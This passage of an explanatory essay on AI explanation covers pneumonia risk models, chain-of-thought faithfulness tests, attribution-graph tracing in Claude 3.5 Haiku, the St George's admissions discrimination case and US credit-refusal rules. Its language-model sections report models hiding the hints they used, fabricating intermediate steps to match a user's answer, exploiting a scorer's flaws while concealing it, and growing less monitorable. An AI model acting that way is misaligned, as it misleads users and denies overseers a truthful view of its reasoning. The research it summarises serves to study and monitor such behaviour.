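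Those figures match the 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which used a smaller set of 2,287 patients, 1,601 for training and 686 for testing. The models there predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The network, an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, scored 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.774, but it had reached 0.829 when trained on only half as many patients, so Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of choosing its inputs had lowered its score. The program that learned rules was more readable than the network and scored 0.851 with just 35 rules, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network therefore had a large lead only over a badly fitted logistic regression.

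The larger dataset points the same way. In 1997, all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of one another, and the team estimated that it would take at least 27,000 cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues obtained these scores for deaths from pneumonia and for returns to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Return to hospital (AUC) |
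|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on hospital readmission. Its curves also worked better than the bands into which physicians had divided age and other measurements for logistic regression. When the researchers fitted the additive model to those bands instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

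Rudin argues from results like these that people rarely have to choose between accuracy and readability when the data is a table of meaningful inputs. Vaughan and Wallach, more cautiously, find significant evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in healthcare and criminal justice. Neither view extends to raw images, sound or text. These contain huge numbers of inputs that mean little on their own, and neural networks do much better on them than additive models.

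Current evidence on tabular data is more mixed than Rudin's argument suggests. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. The paper concludes that readability reduced predictive performance in that case, and that an accurate black box with separate explanations can be the better choice. Out of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box ranked about 17 more correctly, which matters if the model is used to make decisions about many people.

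But the additive model in that comparison used splines, the smooth curves that had done worse than small trees on pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues found that their spline model was about as accurate as logistic regression and roughly 0.014 behind their best additive model. A stronger additive model might also have closed part of the gap in the newer comparison, though not necessarily all of it. The explanations in the other approach carry risks too. While preparing the comparison, the researchers found that reading the wrong entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation, and they wrote a test to catch the mistake.

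The best argument for accepting a less readable model is that small gains can be worth a lot. Cooper and colleagues calculated that their network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, while physicians had treated 280 at home. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. They estimated that applying the network's advice to all pneumonia patients in American emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year at 1994 prices.

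However, physicians had treated 132 of those 394 patients in hospital. The calculation assumes that these 132 would have done just as well at home, but the paper says this isn't known. If some of them did well because of hospital care, as the asthma patients had, the network's advice would be less safe than its score suggests. A higher AUC on the same records wouldn't show that the advice is safe, because a model can also get a higher AUC by learning which patients the hospitals treated best.

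## Language models: written reasoning and traced computation

The additive models that did so well on pneumonia need a table of meaningful inputs, which text doesn't provide. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can draw a readable curve for each of them. But unlike the pneumonia models, it can write out the steps towards an answer in ordinary English before giving it. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

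Suppose a customer asks a language model which of two loans will cost less in total, one with 24 payments of 95 or one with 36 payments of 68. The model writes that 24 × 95 = 2,280, that 36 × 68 = 2,448, and that the first loan is cheaper. MYCIN also gave a conclusion with its support when a user asked HOW, but it printed the rules it had run, so its trace matched the computation by construction. The language model's steps are output from the same network that produces the answer, and nothing in the network's construction guarantees that the steps produced the answer.

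The written multiplications may well have led to the model's conclusion. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text so far. Once it has written "2,280" and "2,448", it computes its conclusion from text that includes them. But that text also includes the customer's question. If she mentioned that her brother recommends the first loan, his opinion could settle the answer before the model had written any arithmetic, and she would still see the same two multiplications.

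Training doesn't remove this doubt. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that the model thus learns to write reasoning that helps it score well, while people use that reasoning to predict how the model will behave. Reasoning can help the model score well and still lack the information people need to predict what it will do.

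For some problems, developers can again guarantee a faithful record of how an answer was produced, of the kind MYCIN's rules provided. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a small program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program provides this record, although it doesn't show why the model wrote that program and not another. The method fails for open-ended questions that can't be turned into code.

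### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers often plant an influence on its answer. For example, they ask a multiple-choice chemistry question, and the model answers B. They ask again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C, and the model answers C. If nothing else has changed, the hint caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. If it gives only chemical reasons for C, it has left out something that changed the answer.

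The result is usually a rate. If a hint changes the model's answers to 30 of 100 questions and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, the model scores 12/30, or 40 per cent. The other 70 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work Young summarises. They added features to prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention these features. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per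 cent of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than faithful ones. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which makes 41,832 runs in all. The questions came from two standard sets, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

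DeepSeek's newer model scored far above the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues measured for the older one. Part of the gap may come from differences in scoring, because researchers must decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. In other work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between the two DeepSeek models is probably too wide for scoring alone to explain. Faithfulness therefore seems to vary from model to model, and developers would have to measure it again whenever they retrain one, whereas MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design.

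The rate at which models acknowledged hints also varied by type of hint. It was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A reader who saw how often it reported harmful hints might wrongly conclude that it reported everything it used.

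Young also compares models' reasoning with the answers they then give users. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. That may be true, but answers are also shorter and leave out much else, and a keyword shows only that the hint came up, not that the model admitted following it. In either case, a user who sees only the answer learns much less than one who can read the reasoning.

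### What the hint test can miss

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can fail the hint test, by not mentioning the hint, and still have faithfully written down the reasoning it used. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look harder at C, find a sound argument for it and choose C because of that argument. The written argument would then be incomplete, since it leaves out what prompted the second look, but not false. The test can't distinguish this case from one in which the model copied the professor's answer and made up an argument to fit.

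A model can also pass the test with a misleading account, for example by mentioning the professor's opinion and falsely claiming to have checked it independently.

Another weakness is that researchers can only check for influences they planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids this by looking for contradictions in the answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, at least one of its two arguments must be wrong. If it also changes its argument to support the same answer, its stated reasons probably didn't determine that answer. The paper found unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

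A more direct check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the model's answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps. If someone changes 2,280 to 2,580 in the loan example and the model now recommends the second loan, its answer depended on that figure. If it still recommends the first, the arithmetic did not determine the answer. The researchers found that how much answers depended on the written reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

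### Steps the model needs

That variation supports the best argument for reading written reasoning. A language model performs a limited number of operations in sequence for each token. It can extend a calculation beyond that limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, as a person uses paper for long division. On a problem that needs this, the written steps must contribute to the answer, because the model couldn't reach it without them. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, many of which probably have less need for written steps, so those tests may show written reasoning at its least reliable.

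Readers may not need a complete account either. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If a model asked to repair a program writes that it could delete the failing test, its developers have learned something important, even if the text omits other influences. Young credits Baker and colleagues with this distinction between reasoning that mirrors the computation exactly and reasoning that is informative enough to be useful.

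The evidence for the weaker claim is fairly good. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that unfaithful chains were longer, because a long chain can omit a hint and still reveal much about what the model is doing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites three studies from 2025 that found such monitoring highly informative in practice, but warns that nothing guarantees it will remain so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, while cautioning that the opportunity may be fragile.

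### How the evidence changed in 2026

If written reasoning is most reliable where a model can't manage without it, then it matters how much a model can do without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but an increase this large means a model can do many more tasks without showing its steps.

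OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without writing as their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls. This will be hard to avoid because lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so the ordinary work of improving models also reduces their need to write steps down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect.

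The same study examined how well models can control the content of their reasoning. A typical test tells a model to reason in a particular language and checks whether it does. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at following such instructions, and took this as a good sign, since a model that can't shape its reasoning is less likely to disguise it. Control even declined with more training after the text-prediction stage. By November, OpenAI's researchers had found that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, and data written by other models can increase control. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, but that result no longer offers much reassurance that reasoning will stay candid with further training.

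AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. It is also not settled that more control makes reasoning less informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* treats this as an open question. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but still concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

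Training can also change what a model does without a matching change in what it writes. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. In MYCIN, by contrast, changing a rule changed both the program's behaviour and its explanation.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from AISI, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI also found a marked drop in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that takes long reasoning to carry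 out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Developers may be able to restore information that a model's written reasoning has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a training method that substantially restored this information after compression or pressure from a monitor had degraded it, and that also improved models that had not been degraded. However, the training aims at text from which a reader can predict behaviour. A model could achieve that by learning to describe its behaviour well, and the description might still differ from the computation that produced the behaviour.

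### Tracing the computation inside the network

Researchers can also study a model's computation directly, without relying on what the model writes about itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. It presents diagrams, called attribution graphs, that show some of the steps the network took from a particular prompt to a particular word.

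The researchers first needed units that a person could name. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, seemingly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. To label a feature, they looked at passages of text that activated it. One feature might be active at mentions of Texas, for example, and another just before the name of a capital city.

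They then built a replacement model, a copy of the original in which these features replace the neurons. The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt they added "error nodes" that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much the features fail to capture. The researchers kept the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and did not try to explain them.

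The researchers used the replacement model to draw a graph for a single prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each link shows how strongly one feature raised or lowered another's activation. Because the full graph is too large to read, they removed the parts that contributed little and grouped related features by hand. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

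A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of chosen features in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital.

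As in the hint test, researchers change one thing and observe the result, but in these interventions they change a step inside the network. The interventions don't confirm every link, because the researchers' method guarantees that some effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

One of their examples resembles a MYCIN consultation. They described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and, to a lesser extent, the blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms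 of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested loss of appetite, a symptom of its second hypothesis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

A physician who typed WHY in MYCIN would have got much the same information about which diagnosis the question was meant to test and which findings had suggested it. But this was a textbook case. In a different case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain. That is an excellent question for distinguishing two possible heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had asked it for that reason.

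### Two accounts of 36 + 59

The clearest conflict between a traced computation and a model's own account comes from simple arithmetic. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other computes only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The answer is 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

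The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph showed the two paths instead. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people mostly describe their own methods, but it developed its way of adding because that produced correct answers.

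Asking users whether an explanation makes sense would not catch this error, because Haiku's account is clear, mathematically sound and consistent with the answer. It is wrong only about what happened in the network. Haiku gave the account after answering in one word, so the example doesn't show that steps written before an answer are equally unreliable. If Haiku had written out the carrying first, the written figures might well have contributed to the result.

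In another of their examples, Haiku wrote its steps before its answer. It was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The graph showed that it had found 0.8 by working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.76, so someone checking roughly might have accepted 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem instead involved the square root of 64, which Haiku can calculate, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

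The hint test could have shown that the suggested answer influenced the result, but not how. The graph shows how the model used the hint to produce a false intermediate step. It doesn't show why the model relied on the hint, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, which an investigator usually wouldn't have.

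Tracing can reveal something that a model has been trained not to mention. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring program, which, for example, gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Those researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws. Features representing the flaws were still active in all 100 of the short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried. For one poem, suppressing these features cut the probability that the model would start the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

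### How often tracing works

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied how the model plans rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the method had missed the plan.

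A success rate of about a quarter is useful for research, where one clear case can prove that a mechanism exists. It would be far too low for a bank or hospital that owed an explanation to every person affected. The estimate depends on what the researchers found satisfying and applies to one model from 2024.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) later announced software that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, along with a website for exploring the graphs. Researchers outside the company can now produce traces and test them by intervention, which they could not do with Haiku because its weights are private. This makes the method easier to check, but doesn't by itself make the graphs more complete.

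### Compared with a rule trace

| | MYCIN's rule trace | Written reasoning | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Guaranteed for the rules, though not for the program's account of why it skipped one | Not guaranteed; varies with the model and the task | A hypothesis that interventions on the original model can support |
| Readability | Easy when the chain of rules is short | Ordinary language, but sometimes tens of thousands of words long | Requires specialists to label, prune and group features |
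| Completeness | Covers every rule and answer that supported the conclusion | Can omit an influence without any sign that something is missing | Omits most of the mechanism, though error nodes show part of the gap |

Both of the newer records are incomplete. In the graph, a large error node marks a place where something is missing. Written reasoning has no such marker, so a chain of thought that leaves out the professor's hint reads as smoothly as one written without a hint. The graph is therefore better evidence of what a network did, where one is available. But specialists need time to make it, so it can't replace a trace that any user could call up by typing a word. A practical compromise would be to read the written reasoning routinely and trace the computation in the few cases where a great deal depends on whether the reasoning is true.

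Comparing the written reasoning with the traced computation matters less when the reader can check the answer directly. A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof, and its validity doesn't depend on how the network produced it. Likewise, the customer comparing loans can do the two multiplications herself. Faithfulness matters when the reader can't check the conclusion independently, or wants to know whether something improper influenced it. For example, a model can give a sound argument for refusing a loan and still have been influenced by the applicant's surname.

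Language models also have the reverse of the problem Clancey found in MYCIN, which could accurately report that it had applied its tetracycline rule but could not explain why the rule was sound. A language model can readily give a medical reason for withholding the drug from a child, and the reason may be a good one, but the physician can't tell from the text whether it influenced the model's advice.

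## St George's medical school: written rules that discriminated

An applicant's surname could influence a language model's advice on a loan without appearing in the model's written reasons. In the 1980s, the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London also used surnames, but anyone who ran it could see a surname change the score. Mohseni and colleagues wrote that fairness was "not necessarily problematic" in rule-based systems, and this program is an obvious case to cite against that claim.

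IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing the program in the 1970s. About 2,000 people applied each year for 150 places. The assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so the first reading largely determined who got an offer. Franglen wanted to save the assessors the great deal of time this reading took. He also hoped that a program would be fairer than the assessors because it would apply the same standard to everyone.

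He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote the program to imitate them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that by 1979 the program's scores correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial selection.

### What a name cost

The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from two proxies, the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program had an explicit entry for "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and the score depended on it.

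The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that a non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points and that women lost three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's, saw what this did to one applicant. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that the applicant scored 19 when entered as a white man and 37 when entered as a non-Caucasian woman. High scores were bad. With 19 the applicant would have got an interview, and with 37 a rejection. Collier was writing 34 years later, but his figures fit the Commission's, because the difference of 18 is 15 plus 3. The program seems simply to have added the penalties:

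$$\text{score} = A + 15N + 3F$$

Here $A$ stands for everything else on the form, $N$ is 1 for a non-European name and $F$ is 1 for a woman. By this formula, the same applicant would have scored 22 as a white woman and 34 as a non-Caucasian man.

A penalty changes the result only for applicants who would otherwise have got an interview by a margin smaller than the penalty. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the same number for non-Caucasian applicants alone. Sixty is three per cent of all applicants, but most of the 2,000 never faced the larger penalty, so the proportion among those who did must have been a good deal higher. Over the four years that the program did the screening, up to 240 people may have lost an interview.

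### Between written rules and learning

Accounts differ on where the 15 and the 3 came from, which matters for the comparison with learning systems. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the program followed a careful analysis of how staff chose, and further changes brought it into line with the panel. Franglen told colleagues that its rules came from data on earlier admissions. In *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*, Buckley (2016) retells a story from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, writing that the program was trained to adjust its own weights to previous years' admissions data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* lists past admission and rejection decisions among the data the program used.

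The sources agree that past decisions shaped the weights, but not on whether a person or a computer adjusted them. Lowry and Macpherson wrote within days of the Commission's report, and their description sounds like repeated revision by hand. Buckley's version is second-hand, was written decades later, and includes a penalty for working-class postcodes that doesn't appear in the other accounts. Revision by hand therefore seems more likely.

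Either way, the program falls between written rules and learning. A person decided to give it an entry for race, just as the bank in the loan example decided to use the debt ratio. But the size of the penalty came at least partly from matching records, like the weight of 5 in the learned loan formula.

Because Franglen tested the program against past decisions, the penalties also looked like an improvement. Suppose the selectors had discriminated exactly as much as the program later did. The number of interviews was fixed, so each of the 60 people they turned away because of this made room for someone else. A program without penalties would have disagreed with the selectors about 120 of the 2,000 applicants for this reason alone. If the program with penalties agreed with the selectors in 94 per cent of cases, removing them could have reduced this to 88 per cent. Making the program fairer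 would have lowered its score on Franglen's test, just as correcting the asthma curve would have lowered the pneumonia model's score.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected existing bias and added none. Its agreement with the selectors supports this only roughly. IEEE Spectrum describes the 90 to 95 per cent as the share of cases in which the computer and the panel agreed. If that's right, they still disagreed about 100 to 200 applicants in every 2,000, so the program could have been somewhat harsher or milder than the people it copied. It was also slower to change than a panel might have been, since new selectors can join and existing ones can change their minds. After 1982 the school was still applying a standard fitted to decisions from the 1970s.

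### How it came to light

Collier had noticed a handwritten number on the application forms of students he interviewed and suspected that it decided who got an interview. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how selection worked. The one reply he got didn't address his concerns, and the dean told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the computer program.

In November 1986 Collier happened to pass the open door of an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was processing applications. He saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to change the answers for one applicant, which produced the scores of 19 and 37. Franglen then walked in. When Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." He may have meant an earlier version of the program or the selectors before it. The next day Collier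 and Aggrey Burke, another senior lecturer, wrote to the Commission.

IEEE Spectrum gives a different account of this part, in which staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants had already reviewed the program and noticed that it used names and places of birth. Franglen assured them that these rules would have only a marginal effect, and Collier and Burke went to the Commission after hearing about the review. Collier doesn't mention such a review in 1986, though he writes that a senior committee examined the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong.

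Both accounts agree that people inside the school had a chance to see the problem before the Commission did. Evans had raised it in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". The school maintained that it hadn't known about the racial element and that nobody had raised it when the program came up for review. This may be true of many staff. The Commission's criticism was that many didn't know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report it.

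The rules were readable for four years, but this protected no one. Someone had to answer the question about ethnicity before the program could score an application, so the evidence that it used ethnicity was on the screen each time. According to IEEE Spectrum, many staff regarded the program as unquestionable and never asked how it told applicants apart. The applicants had the strongest reason to ask, but they couldn't see the program.

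### Why the weights were proof

Collier had asked the program a What If question, and he already knew which inputs to change. Everything else about the applicant stayed the same, so the 18 points could only have come from sex and race.

Nobody could have run this test on the selectors. A selector who sees the same form twice may remember it, and two real applicants always differ in more than their names. With many applicants and few places, a selector can nearly always give a respectable reason for rejecting a particular person, and may sincerely believe it.

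Researchers who want to detect discrimination by people therefore need statistics on large groups. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to the 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and other differences, they found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnicity itself did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. This is strong evidence of discrimination in the system as a whole, but it required data on thousands of applicants, and unmeasured differences might explain part of the gap. It also couldn't show any individual whether she had been rejected because of her name, whereas at St George's it was enough to run the program twice for one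 applicant.

The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, as Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The Commission chose not to serve the formal notice that the law allowed, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

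Buckley quotes a newspaper of the time, in which a spokesperson for the Commission said there was no reason to think that selectors at St George's discriminated more than selectors elsewhere. If so, the school was caught because it had put its practice into a program. This creates an awkward incentive for institutions to leave their criteria unwritten, because discrimination is then harder to prove.

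The explicit penalty was also easy to challenge on its merits. A trace could show that a name had added 15 points, but someone still had to justify adding them. Lowry and Macpherson consider the defence that some doctors from overseas speak too little English to practise. They reply that everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of English, and that a foreign name is a poor test of it anyway. The only remaining reason for the 15 points was that earlier selectors had marked such people down. That explains how the penalty got into the program but doesn't justify it, much as intensive care explained the asthma rule without justifying it.

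### A better record than most

St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most medical schools in London. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. They found this more worrying than reassuring because it raised the question of what was happening at the other schools.

Part of the explanation is that many of these students got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill places still empty after the exam results. They had the grades, regardless of how the program had scored their forms. Younge reports that 37 per cent of non-Caucasian entrants got their places through clearing, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian entrants.

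The overall figure could hide a large difference between clearing and the ordinary route. If 12 per cent of 150 entrants were non-Caucasian, that would be 18 people, about 7 of whom came through clearing and 11 by the ordinary route. Of the other 132, about 15 came through clearing and 117 by the ordinary route. Non-Caucasian students would then make up about 31 per cent of the clearing intake but only 9 per cent of the ordinary one. These figures are approximate, partly because the two sources define the groups slightly differently.

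Even with the 9 per cent figure, we can't tell whether the ordinary route was fair without knowing how many applicants belonged to each group and how well qualified they were. Lowry and Macpherson point out that nobody could obtain the national figures, because the form didn't record race. The Commission recommended adding a question about race, and the admissions bodies began to monitor applicants by race in 1990. The school had used race even though it wasn't on the form, and the omission made the effect harder for anyone else to measure.

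### What is left of the claim

The St George's case refutes the stronger claim that fairness became a problem because systems began to learn. Someone decided to give the program entries for race and sex, and partly fitting it to data affected only how large the penalties were. So although the program could be counted as a learning system, it would still have discriminated if Franglen had picked the number 15 himself. The selectors had already been discriminating in the same way without a program.

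The survey's actual wording is consistent with the St George's case, partly because "not necessarily" allows for exceptions. Mohseni and colleagues also write about "ensuring the fairness of an algorithm", and they attribute the difficulty to the obstacles to making complex machine learning transparent. Their table describes fair AI as enabling people to analyse the fairness of models and data. On this reading, the claim is that people could check a rule-based system for unfairness without special methods, whether or not they would find any. St George's supports that claim, because the check took only a few minutes once somebody who cared about the answer examined the program.

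However, "ensuring" fairness takes more than being able to check it. The Commission aimed most of its remedies at the people involved in selection. It wanted them all to find out what such a program contained, be trained on discrimination, and never leave a stage of the process to one person. This is accountability in the survey's sense, and a school would need it just as much if the system had learned from data.

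Developers have since built admissions systems that learn entirely from data. AI Incident Database's *Automated admissions screening systems* includes GRADE, which the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used to score PhD applications from 2013 to 2019. The model was trained on past admissions decisions, and critics said it could reproduce old inequities. The university said people still evaluated every application. Collier's test would not be enough if such a model discriminated through proxies, because there might be no entry for ethnicity to change.

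## Credit refusals: the legal duty to give reasons

Rejected applicants to St George's could not find out that their names had counted against them. American lenders, by contrast, have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, a duty Congress imposed to fight discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress amended the Act to extend the ban to race, religion, national origin and age, and to require lenders to state specific reasons for a refusal.

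*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that, according to the legislative record, lawmakers expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. Lawmakers also wanted refused applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their applications or correct errors. Congress thus linked explanation to fairness about four decades before Mohseni and colleagues listed both under transparent AI.

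Stated reasons serve the first purpose only if they are true. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of her race and hide it by giving "length of credit history" as the reason.

### What the letter must contain

Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, rules out vague answers. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. The CFPB doesn't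 fix the number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

The law therefore requires only the main items of a faithful trace, not a justification. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The applicant gets less information than a physician using MYCIN, who could read the whole rule.

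### Reasons from a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each item in an applicant's record and compare the total with a pass mark. Anyone can add up the points on paper, but the points usually come from data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains how they are calculated. The developer gives each category, such as using more than 80 per cent of one's card limits, a "weight of evidence", using the same calculation as the phone's naive Bayes model for sounds. If 30 per cent of past borrowers who defaulted and 10 per cent of the others were in that category, the weight of evidence is $\ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10$. The developer multiplies this value by a coefficient from a logistic regression to get the category's contribution to the score.

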